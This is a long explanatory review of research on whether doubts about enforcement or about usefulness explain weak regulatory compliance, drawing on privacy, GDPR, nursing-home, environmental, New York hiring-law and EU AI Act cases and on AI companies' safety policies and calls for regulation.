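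Developers can also change the policy to match the software. When a team in a large German education organisation stops using a tool, it deletes the relevant passage from the privacy policy and informs the lawyers, apparently without waiting for approval. This keeps the policy accurate, but a company could use the same method to avoid removing deleted customers' data from its backups, by announcing that it keeps the data indefinitely. It could then still be breaking the law even though its policy was accurate.

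Developers sometimes help to loosen the controls. One developer in German healthcare insisted that software without documentation isn't finished, but had agreed with the compliance staff to relax some of the documentation and to skip a full test of the app before small security fixes. This would look worse in an audit, but it may have protected patients better, because a security weakness stays open for longer when the fix has to wait for a full test.

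These are the developers' own accounts. Saha and colleagues did not examine any code or interview the lawyers, who might have blamed the developers. They also chose people who already knew their software needed a privacy policy, so the participants were probably more attentive to privacy than most developers. "Symbolic compliance" is the researchers' interpretation of what the developers described, and some of the gaps could be ordinary mistakes.

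### What one company's developers thought was worth doing

Engineers may also neglect a rule because they think following it does no good. They can doubt that a rule is useful while fully expecting an inspection.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied compliance at a start-up that makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the EU AI Act. They suggested ways to meet each one, then charted the suggestions by impact and effort.

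The team mostly rated requirements that helped users or the developers themselves as high-impact. It placed human oversight and telling users that they were dealing with AI in or near the "quick wins" area, which meant high impact for little effort. Logging what the system did was also high-impact but took more work. The team put technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance in the "money pit", which meant low impact for high effort. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage seriously with requirements that improve the product and treat those that mainly serve auditors as box-ticking.

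The ratings support only part of that conclusion. If the developers took "impact" to mean impact on the product, a document for auditors would score low almost by definition, however important it was for public safety. The team also struggled to see what it had to do to meet the data governance requirement, because the company used other firms' AI models and didn't train its own.

The researchers then followed three of the actions for eight weeks. Few other studies have recorded both what engineers thought of a duty and what happened next.

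| Action | The team's view | Time spent | Result after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install logging software | High impact, high effort | 32 hours | In use, but records the customer's organisation and not the individual user |
| Check that the product tells users about the AI | High impact, low effort | 2 hours | The product already did so, and the team recorded this |
| Draw diagrams of the system | Low impact, high effort | 8 hours | Diagrams finished, but the full documentation still incomplete |

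The company drew the diagrams even though the developers said they had negligible value beyond compliance. The governance officer interviewed three developers and drew the diagrams with them, so the work didn't depend on anyone's enthusiasm. The logging project was popular, but it nearly ran into trouble when a technical problem came up on the first day and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer delivery was due. In these cases, having someone responsible for the task and enough time for it seems to have mattered at least as much as whether developers thought it useful.

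Three actions at one small company are too little evidence to settle the question, and the researchers picked them to illustrate different attitudes. The developers' low opinion of documentation might have had an effect later, when someone had to keep the diagrams up to date. The developers had already named maintenance as a significant concern.

### Doubt about usefulness or doubt about enforcement?

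The workshop gives some reason to think that doubt about usefulness explains engineers' attitudes better than doubt about enforcement. The developers ranked documentation near the bottom of 14 requirements from the same law, even though documents are among the easiest things for an authority to check. If fear of inspection had determined what they cared about, documentation should have ranked near the top.

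But the researchers never asked about enforcement, such as inspections or fines. Their questionnaires covered matters such as product quality, competition for resources and customers' trust. None of the company's products counted as high-risk under the Act, so most of these duties did not legally apply to it, but its managers had chosen to prepare early. The developers therefore had little reason to think about punishment, and their answers can't show how they would have weighed it against usefulness.

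The answers may also make the workshop look better than it was. Afterwards, one participant wrote of seeing governance "less like a necessary evil". The questionnaires asked for participants' names, which were optional, and went to the colleague who had organised the workshop and whose job was to make governance succeed. Even so, seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources. That answer is more convincing because the organiser wouldn't have hoped to hear it.

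Doubt about enforcement and doubt about usefulness probably affect different decisions. Managers who expect an inspection have a reason to pay for compliance, whatever they think of the rule. Engineers rarely pay the fine, and managers often can't judge the quality of their work, so how carefully engineers do it may depend more on whether it seems to help anyone. If so, doubt about enforcement leads companies to do nothing, while doubt about usefulness leads them to produce diagrams that nobody updates. This explanation is plausible, but no study described here has tested it.

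A company's weak compliance with a rule can also lead its engineers to think the rule is useless. Deng and colleagues cite research on regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, where companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the skills or support to do it. After a few years of filling in forms that change nothing, an engineer could reasonably conclude that fairness testing is a waste of time.

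To compare doubt about enforcement with doubt about usefulness as explanations, researchers could ask engineers how likely an inspection is for each requirement and whether the work it demands helps anyone. Someone who hadn't seen the answers would then inspect the work. If engineers neglected the duties they thought useless even when they expected an inspection, doubt about usefulness would be the better explanation.

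### Measuring the company and the engineer

A researcher who counts policies and certificates will overestimate how well companies comply. The start-up in the workshop had a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms that the organisation has processes for governing AI, but not that a particular product keeps the right logs. A privacy policy doesn't show what an app does with people's data either. Nearly all the studies that have compared policies with what apps do found mismatches, according to Saha and colleagues, often because outside advertising or analytics software collects data that the policy doesn't mention. Some of those companies may not have known about the mismatch, but their documents would still have passed a check.

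Comparing an engineer's beliefs with a company's conduct can also mislead, because the engineer may not be the person who decides whether to comply. Suppose that managers' doubts about enforcement have a correlation of −.50 with their companies' compliance, and that engineers' doubts have a correlation of .30 with their managers' doubts. If the engineers' doubts have no effect of their own, their correlation with compliance will be only −.15 (.30 multiplied by −.50). A survey of 200 engineers, each from a different company, would fail to detect a correlation that small more than 40% of the time. The researchers might then wrongly conclude that doubt about enforcement is harmless, because they surveyed engineers instead of the managers who made the decisions.

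Asking managers too would help, as long as someone also inspects the product. Researchers could find out whether engineers' own doubts matter by looking at tasks that engineers can do or skip without anyone's permission, such as telling the lawyers that a new tool sends customers' data to an advertiser.

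## What happens to conduct when expected enforcement changes

If doubt about enforcement affects conduct, people should behave differently when their expectations change. A single survey can't show this, but *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer. In the summer of 2019, researchers at three German universities wrote to the owners of websites that broke the GDPR, varied how they described the problem, and scanned every site four times a day to see who fixed it.

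### An experiment on 4,754 websites

The fault concerned Google Analytics, a service that shows website owners how people use their sites. It sends each visitor's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, to Google. German authorities held that owners had to switch on a setting that makes Google cut off the end of the address before storing it, and a German court had recently agreed. About one in eight of the 1.3 million German sites the researchers scanned used the service without this setting.

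Maass and colleagues chose this fault because a scanner can detect it from outside and owners have no good reason to leave it unfixed. They excluded public bodies, which the fines don't cover, and randomly assigned the owners of 4,754 sites to a control group that received nothing or to one of 18 groups that received messages. The messages came by letter or email from a private citizen, a computer science group at one university or a law group at another. Some described the fault as harmful to visitors' privacy. Others called it a breach of the GDPR, and the rest called it a breach and added that the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of annual turnover.

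The table shows how many owners in each group had fixed the fault about five weeks later, before any reminders went out. In the control group, 7.0% had fixed it.

| Sender and medium | Privacy | GDPR | GDPR and fine | Difference the fine made (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, email | 20.2% | 36.2% | 35.7% | −0.5 |
| Computer scientists, email | 18.0% | 37.6% | 39.0% | +1.4 |
| Lawyers, email | 34.4% | 34.4% | 47.7% | +13.3 |
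| Citizen, letter | 30.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% | +2.1 |
| Computer scientists, letter | 31.5% | 45.4% | 48.1% | +2.7 |
| Lawyers, letter | 37.5% | 44.4% | 60.6% | +16.2 |
| All groups | 30.4% | 43.4% | 49.9% | +6.5 |

Most of the improvement came from telling owners about the fault. Even the privacy message, which didn't mention the law, raised the repair rate by 23 percentage points over the control group. Calling the fault a breach of the GDPR added 13 points, and mentioning the fine added another 6.5. Letters worked better than emails (44.4% against 33.7%), perhaps partly because spam filters blocked some of the emails.

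By the end of the study, after a reminder, 56.6% of the owners who had received a message had fixed the fault, compared with 9.2% of the control group. These later figures are less useful for isolating the effect of the fine because the researchers mistakenly included the wording about fines in every reminder letter from the lawyers, even those to owners whose first letter hadn't mentioned a fine.

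### Why the fine worked only for the lawyers

The average of 6.5 points is misleading because almost all of the effect came from the lawyers' messages. Mentioning the fine raised the repair rate by about 15 points when the message came from the lawyers and by less than two points when it came from anyone else. Judging by the published margins of error, this gap is probably not due to chance, but it needs some caution because the comparison was picked out after seeing the results.

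The fine was the same whoever mentioned it. Maass and colleagues suggest that owners consider whether the sender can and will act if they ignore the message. In Germany, competitors can send a company that breaks the rules a formal warning and charge it for the cost, and the press had predicted a wave of such warnings under the GDPR. An owner might reasonably expect a law group, but not a computer scientist, to take the matter further.

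The result fits the expected-punishment model quite well. A maximum fine of 4% of turnover makes the possible punishment severe, but it has little effect unless someone seems likely to get the fine imposed. Owners may also have trusted lawyers more on a question of law, and those who answered a later survey did find the lawyers' messages the most trustworthy. But if trust explained the result, the lawyers should also have done better with the plain GDPR message, and they did no better than the other senders.

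The researchers didn't measure how likely owners thought a fine was. Their survey of 477 owners covered whether they had known about the fault, whether they trusted the message and what help they wanted. Mentioning a fine may have made owners expect one, or just reminded them to deal with the message promptly. The experiment shows that a threat can change observed compliance, but not that it does so by strengthening owners' belief that the rule can be enforced.

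Doubt about enforcement also can't explain most of the original breaches. Only 12.7% of the owners surveyed had known that the setting was off, and nearly a fifth hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics. Of the 54 owners who explained why they still hadn't fixed the fault, 22 said they hadn't known about it and 20 said they didn't know how to fix it. Twelve said it wasn't a priority, the only common answer that could easily hide a belief that nobody would punish them.

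Because of the mistake with the reminders, all three groups received the same warning about the fine. Among owners who had ignored a first letter from the lawyers, 45.3% of those already warned about the fine fixed the fault after the reminder, compared with 31.5% of those whose first letter had mentioned only the GDPR and 29.6% of those whose first letter had mentioned only privacy. Surprisingly, the repeated threat was followed by more fixes than the new one. The researchers suspect that some people recognised the letterhead and didn't read the second letter closely. If so, people may be less likely to notice an authority's threats when it has sent a mild reminder first, but the researchers had no proper comparison group for testing this.

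The repair was also unusually easy. Among sites checked with the researchers' online tool that then became compliant, a quarter did so within 3.3 minutes of the first check. Over a third of the owners who complied simply removed Google Analytics. If a repair costs €50 of someone's time and the fine would be €10,000, a 0.5% chance of being fined is enough to justify it. A letter would have to be much more convincing to persuade the company that would need to spend €200,000 clearing its backups.

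Most of the repairs lasted. Seven months after the study, the researchers scanned the sites again and found that the fault had returned on only 3.5% of those that had become compliant.

### Managers' beliefs and inspectors' findings

To see how the belief itself relates to conduct, we need studies in which managers report what they expect and someone else inspects their organisations. In the best example, *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 Australian nursing homes between 1988 and 1990 and compared their answers with official inspection results.

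The homes suit the question better than most technology companies would. They had about 40 employees on average and few middle managers, and 76% of the directors agreed that they had the final say on most important decisions, so the person who held the belief was usually also the one who decided. The inspections were also thorough. A team that included at least one registered nurse spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on 31 federal standards, from fire safety to residents' privacy. Senior nurses working for the researchers rated the same homes independently, and their scores agreed very closely with the inspectors'.

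Braithwaite and Makkai asked each director to estimate the chance that the federal government would find out if a home continually failed six standards, and then the chance of each possible penalty. They also asked how severe each penalty would be, and asked the same questions about the state governments, which kept some older powers over the homes.

Almost none of these beliefs predicted compliance. The expected chance of detection by the federal government, whose inspectors had just visited, had a correlation of .01 with the inspectors' ratings. When the researchers combined the chance and severity of all the penalties, following the expected-punishment model, the correlation was −.01. Only the expected chance of detection by the state government had a significant correlation, .10, which would account for about 1% of the variation in compliance. In the questionnaires that Trang and Brendel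 combined, the certainty of punishment accounted for about 11%.

Even the .10 correlation may be a coincidence. Braithwaite and Makkai tested 17 measures of expected punishment, and about one of them should look significant by chance. The same belief also correlated with the directors' own ratings of their homes, but those ratings are hardly separate evidence, because the interviewers showed the directors the official ratings first. The link did remain when the researchers controlled for differences such as the home's age, size and location, but it disappeared when they put every belief into one model.

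The study tested whether fear of punishment mattered more for some directors than for others. It made no significant difference whether directors owned the home, ran it for profit, often thought about sanctions or disagreed with the standards. Analysing the expensive and cheap standards separately made little difference either.

This is strong evidence against a large effect of expected punishment on these homes, but weaker evidence about engineers who expect no punishment. On average, the directors put the chance of federal detection at 76% and the chance of losing all federal funding after detection at 42%, which the researchers considered unrealistically high. Perhaps it makes little difference whether a manager puts the chance of detection at 60% or 90%, while a fall from 10% to nearly zero would matter. Some directors also said they were only guessing, and guesses weaken any correlation.

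Another problem is that the interviews came after the inspections. A director whose home had failed several standards might have raised their estimate of the chance of detection, which would hide a real deterrent effect. In *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) later used data that followed the homes over time, and again found partial support for the idea that certainty of detection deters violations. Managers' feelings of guilt predicted how well their homes complied later. Expected sanctions deterred less emotional managers but had the opposite effect on more emotional ones. This difference may not be reliable, because the first study didn't find it.

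The researchers warn that it would be "folly" to conclude that regulation can work without the threat of sanctions. All the homes faced inspection and could lose their funding. The studies compare more worried managers with less worried ones under that system, so they can't show what would happen if the government abolished it.

The directors' beliefs about the standards themselves predicted the inspectors' results a little better. The directors rated how desirable and how practical each standard was, and a score combining the two ratings was a modest predictor. This is one of the few findings that link inspected conduct to something close to perceived achievability. It's hard to interpret, though, because the score mixes whether a standard is practical with whether it's worth having, and a director who had just failed a standard had an obvious reason to call it impractical.

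### Where state governments enforced and where they didn't

The Australian study also allows a rough comparison of regulators. South Australia had no state enforcement, while Victoria had the most. South Australian homes had clearly the worst compliance with the federal standards, even after the researchers controlled for measured differences between homes.

A comparison of four states is weak evidence that state enforcement improved compliance. Homes in Queensland and New South Wales also did much better than those in South Australia, although neither state enforced as much as Victoria did. The researchers hadn't checked whether federal inspectors were equally strict in every state. Stricter inspectors in South Australia could have made homes there look worse even if they complied as well as homes elsewhere. Directors' beliefs about punishment didn't explain compliance within any of the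 four states, so if state enforcement did matter, it may have worked through habits or closer contact with officials.

American data on workplace safety give better evidence that inspections change outcomes. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990) examined 6,842 factories between 1979 and 1985. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, inspected some of them. The paper found that inspections deterred the factories that received them, and that enforcement in general had a delayed effect on others. It measured injuries, which are closer than paperwork to the harm the rules aim to prevent. But injury rates also tended to correct themselves over a few years, so when an agency inspects factories after a bad year, some of the improvement that follows would have happened anyway. A careful study has to allow for this. The data also don't show what the factories' managers expected.

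Research of this quality is fairly rare. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) comments on a meta-analysis of corporate deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite thought specialists would be surprised by how many useful studies the meta-analysis found, but acknowledged that most of the tests had limits.

### When another company is fined

If a fine works by making other companies more afraid, managers who remember more fines should expect more punishment, and those who expect more punishment should do more to comply. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) tested both predictions in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. They chose eight serious penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2000, such as a $1.3 million fine on a Florida utility that discharged poorly treated wastewater. They then telephoned the people responsible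 for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and states.

Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, though 89% could remember a fine on some other company. Half recalled eight or fewer fines nationwide over the previous year or two, while Louisiana alone had fined 31 companies in a single year. Of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed too low by about a factor of ten. These people were much less informed than the expected-punishment model assumes, although their job was to keep their employers out of this kind of trouble.

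Even so, 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led their company to act. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third had installed new equipment. People who could describe particular cases were more likely to report action, and their odds rose by a factor of about 2.7 for each case, up to two.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain this. People who saw a higher chance of detection and a fine were not significantly more likely to report that their company had acted. People who expected penalties to close facilities were significantly more likely to report it, but that result was no longer significant without the electroplating companies.

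Thornton and colleagues think that news of a penalty usually has two other effects. It reminds companies that already mean to comply to check that they do, and it reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. The reminder effect resembles the German experiment, where many owners fixed a fault as soon as they heard about it. The reassurance addresses the engineer's doubt that the rule is enforced against competitors. If that doubt affects compliance, a fine on a rival could improve a company's compliance even if its managers feel no more likely to be fined themselves.

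The evidence for reassurance is mostly indirect. Respondents spoke harshly about polluters, and 85% thought the penalty in their industry's case was reasonable. These answers show that respondents approved of punishing offenders, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone would have complied less if the offenders had escaped punishment.

Nobody inspected these facilities, so the study's evidence on conduct is all self-reported. The survey also asked whether companies had ever acted, but asked how people saw the risks now. A manager might have installed new equipment after being frightened by a fine in 1998, then felt safe by the time the researchers called. The survey would then show action without fear. Taking action could also affect what people remember, because someone who spent a month replacing pipes after a rival's accident is likely to remember the accident.

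### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

An official review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 gives some idea of how accurate employers' doubts about enforcement would have been. The law covers automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose civil penalties.

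Employers have to publish the audits, so anyone can look for them on company websites. But finding none doesn't prove that an employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, or may use one that has too little influence on its decisions for the law to apply. Outsiders usually can't tell these cases from a breach.

Suppose a researcher checks 100 employers and finds published audits from ten. Compliance is perfect if only those ten use a tool that the law covers, but it is 20% if 50 employers do. The researcher therefore can't calculate a compliance rate from the number of audits without also finding out which employers use the tools.

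The law also gives employers an incentive not to publish audits. An employer that publishes one reveals to the city that it uses a hiring algorithm, which the city would otherwise have more trouble finding out, and the results may look bad.

In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases that the city had missed (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

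If all 17 were real breaches, the city noticed about 6% of the breaches at companies it had reviewed. The chance of it noticing a breach at an average employer was even lower, since it didn't review most employers. The auditors called the cases potential, though, and may have been wrong about some for the same reason that a missing audit proves little. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The comptroller also criticised how the city handled complaints. Job applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so few are likely to complain.

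An employer who doubted that the city would detect a breach was therefore probably right. But the comptroller didn't ask employers what they had expected, so we can't say how many ignored the law for that reason. Others may have misunderstood the definition or never heard of the law.

The report may change employers' expectations of enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers to expect and prepare for stricter enforcement, though as a law firm it gains work from that advice. But an employer could equally conclude from the report that staying silent worked for two years. A researcher could ask a sample of employers now how likely they think an investigation is, establish which of them use the tools, and check a year later which have published an audit. This would test the hypothesis better than counting audits across the whole city.

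### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

New York City weakly enforced a law that was already in force, whereas companies covered by the EU AI Act had reason to expect that important duties wouldn't apply on time. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission formally proposed a delay on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved the final text on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The EU published it on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

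The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. AI that forms part of products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028, a year after the whole AI Act was originally due to apply.

Other parts of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 as planned. Providers whose generative AI systems were already on the market got four more months to start marking the systems' output. The new regulation also tightens some rules, for instance by banning systems intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

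Some high-risk systems will remain exempt after the new deadline. If a company lawfully sells the first unit before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. For example, a company could launch a recruitment tool on 1 December 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. This gives engineers a reason to finish products early and then avoid improving them, even if they expect enforcement. A researcher inspecting products in 2028 would have to separate these lawful exceptions from breaches.

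The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and official guidance were late, so companies couldn't be sure what would count as compliance. Member states had also been slow to set up enforcement authorities, which could raise a separate doubt about whether the rules would be enforced. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that several countries still hadn't appointed some of their authorities, although others, including Italy and Ireland, had established theirs.

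DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby group, had made the same complaints in February 2026. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) argued that companies couldn't realistically comply without standards, guidance and working authorities. The group had an interest in delay, but the standards really were late. Its argument about authorities is weaker, because companies don't need an inspector to test their software for bias. They may need an official body to approve certain products, but otherwise a missing authority makes punishment less likely without making the work harder.

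### Waiting for standards or no longer expecting a fine

Companies might have stopped preparing as soon as they expected the delay, but good evidence of this is lacking. Lobbyists' statements that compliance was unrealistic don't show what engineers did. The start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied in late 2025 kept preparing, but none of its products were high-risk, so it may not be typical.

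A survey that found many companies pausing would still be hard to interpret, because pausing can be sensible planning even for a company that is certain an inspector will come. Suppose that preparing a high-risk system costs €200,000, and that starting before the standards are ready carries a 40% chance of having to redo half the work. Starting early then costs €240,000 on average. If the deadline moves far enough to let the company wait for the standards, waiting saves an average of €40,000.

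Pausing before the delay became law was riskier, because the original deadline might have stood. If managers were sure that missing it would bring a €10 million fine, waiting to save €40,000 made sense only if they thought the chance of the delay failing was below 0.4%. If they saw only a 3% chance of being fined, they could accept up to about a 13% chance of the delay failing. A company that stopped work in December 2025 was therefore either very confident that the delay would become law or not very worried about being fined, while one that stopped in August 2026 may have been neither.

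The tasks a company stopped may also help show why it stopped them. Its engineers don't need a technical standard to list the AI systems it uses, decide who is responsible for each, or keep records of training data. If the company continued these tasks and postponed only detailed testing and certification, it was probably waiting for the standards. If it dropped everything, it may have stopped fearing punishment, or its managers may have moved the staff to more urgent work.

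Another test would compare companies in countries that have been slow to appoint authorities with similar companies in countries that have a working authority. The standards are late for the whole EU, so if companies in the first group cut back their preparations more, lower expected enforcement would be a plausible reason. The comparison would work best with small companies that sell mainly at home, because companies that sell across the EU may deal with authorities in several countries.

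## AI companies' expectations of regulation and their safety-policy records

A company that expects an inspection may still put off complying if it thinks its rivals will ignore the rule and release their products first. This concern could matter a lot to the companies that build the most capable AI models, because a safety test that delays one gives the others a head start.

### Two companies and one rule

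Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to follow a rule requiring slow, expensive safety tests before a release. If both comply, each earns 4, because neither falls behind the other and customers trust both products. A company that complies alone releases its model too late and earns 0. A company that doesn't comply earns 3 whatever its rival does.

| | Rival complies | Rival doesn't comply |
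|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 4 | 0 |
| Company doesn't comply | 3 | 3 |

If the company thinks the chance that its rival will comply is *q*, complying earns it 4 × *q* on average and not complying earns it 3, so it complies only if *q* is above 75%. At 80% it expects 3.2 from complying and runs the tests, but at 70% it expects only 2.8 and skips them.

The rival reasons the same way. If each company is confident that the other will comply, both comply and neither gains by stopping. If they doubt each other, neither complies, although both would earn more if both did. The law, the cost of the tests and the managers' values can be the same in both cases, so here doubt causes non-compliance.

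More competitors make compliance harder. Suppose a company has four rivals and its earnings fall to 0 if even one of them cheats. If the rivals decide independently, the company has to think each one about 93% likely to comply to be about 75% confident that all four will (0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75).

If the company expects to lose 1 in fines by not complying, it earns 2 instead of 3, and the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. The rival faces the same fine, so the company also has reason to raise its estimate of *q*. A fairly small fine could therefore get both companies to comply, provided each knows that the other faces it.

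In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news site Axios compares the companies' position to a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which a company does best by cheating while its rival complies. If that payoff were 5 instead of 3, the company would cheat even if it were certain that its rival would comply. Reassuring it about the rival would not help unless the expected fine for cheating were more than 1. So doubt about rivals matters only if a company would rather comply alongside them than cheat alone. That preference may vary from rule to rule, since skipping a test could win a company years of customers or lead to a court case against it.

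### What AI staff and their leaders have asked for

AI practitioners were complaining about a lack of oversight before most of today's AI laws existed. Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries between September 2021 and April 2022. Given a list of possible obstacles to ethical AI, 69.7% agreed that the lack of legal frameworks was one, and 68.7% agreed that the lack of monitoring bodies was.

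In the same survey, 77% said their organisations considered ethics in their AI work or had policies on it. Together, these figures mean at least 45 of the 99 people thought monitoring was lacking but reported that their organisation paid attention to ethics. Evidently, people can doubt oversight and still describe their employer as responsible. But respondents could answer yes if their organisation only had a written policy, nobody checked the answers, and 29% of respondents were legal practitioners.

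Employees of the leading AI companies raised a more specific problem in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They were worried about intense competition at a time when AI was speeding up AI research, and they asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace" AI development carried out by AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed. By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

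According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories said the tools for a slowdown don't exist yet. They were asking for the means of enforcement, which someone who thought rules could never be enforced would have little reason to do. In the two-company example, a signatory could be someone who puts the chance of a rival complying at 60% and wants inspections that would raise it above 75%. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking to prepare for later coordination, rather than to slow down immediately.

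The signatures therefore don't show that 1,324 engineers doubt regulation, let alone that they comply less. The signatories were self-selected, signing took little courage once the boss had signed, and nobody recorded how they did their work.

A short questionnaire could separate the two positions. Researchers could ask how likely rivals are to follow a given rule today, and how likely they would be to follow it if outside inspectors could check. Someone who thinks enforcement is hopeless would give low answers to both, while someone who wants the means to enforce the rule would give a low answer to the first and a higher one to the second.

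Amodei has made more detailed proposals. In an essay on 30 November 2026 he warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
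- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- control over the pace of the most advanced AI

The same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate objections. The first is a doubt about whether the rule could work. The second rests partly on Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and it might remain even if a treaty made a pause feasible. Amodei also asks Congress to pass other rules, though he thinks this one is impractical. The survey question "Can AI regulation be enforced?" would miss this distinction, because the answer depends on which regulation the respondent has in mind.

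Companies' positions can also appear to change with the wording. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) described Anthropic's proposal for a globally coordinated agreement to pause AI development or at least slow it down. Amodei's later objection may be mainly to a pause without such coordination, which would make the two statements consistent.

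Amodei also describes a way to make compliance worthwhile before a law exists. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company example, this would raise the payoff from complying alone. If good recruits and loyal customers raised it from 0 to 2, the company would find complying worthwhile even if it put its rival's chance of complying as low as 50%. However, Amodei is a chief executive explaining why his own company's strategy works, and he agrees that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

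Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may find a shared limit on the pace of development easier to accept than its rivals do. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk nevertheless responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, in September. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

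The steps a company takes before its rivals have to follow are better evidence of its views than an essay. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, without waiting for other companies, and has begun working with them. This carries some commercial risk, which suggests that the company either expected others to follow or thought the step worthwhile even if they didn't.

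OpenAI has also asked for rules. In June 2026 it published a plan for a federal framework based on state laws, and the Institute for Security and Technology analysed the plan. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the state's AI safety law, SB 53. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed the law. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon had earlier denied this, saying the company had only submitted comments on harmonising the law with other standards.

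Such requests may be sincere, but companies can also make them without committing to much change. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills and finds that the strictest failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. A leading company gives up little by supporting such a modest law, and it gains some assurance that its rivals will have to follow the same practices.

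### Safety policies with a clause about rivals

A company can protect itself against being the only one to comply by promising to follow a safety rule as long as its rivals do. In the two-company example, suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year and the company can tell after three months whether its rival is complying. If the rival isn't, the company drops the tests and earns nine months' worth of the payoff of 3, or 2.25. Complying at first then has an expected payoff of 4 × *q* + 2.25 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 3 when *q* is above 43%.

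An escape clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival does can make a cautious company more willing to start complying, but it also makes stopping easier. If a company wrongly concludes that its rival has relaxed its safeguards and relaxes its own, the rival may respond by doing the same. The risk is greatest for safeguards that outsiders can't see. Companies can read each other's published safety reports, but they can't easily check how a rival monitors its models internally.

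All three leading companies have had a clause that ties their safeguards partly to what other developers do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, whether the company adopts the framework's measures depends partly on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some measures would do society little good if only one company applied them. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

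The clauses show that the companies planned for rivals who wouldn't comply. Companies can plan for events they consider unlikely, so the clauses don't establish how likely anyone thought this was, or that engineers worked less carefully because of it.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In the new version, the company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls the change a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urges Anthropic to reverse it. The institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, also praises Anthropic's safety framework as comparatively detailed.

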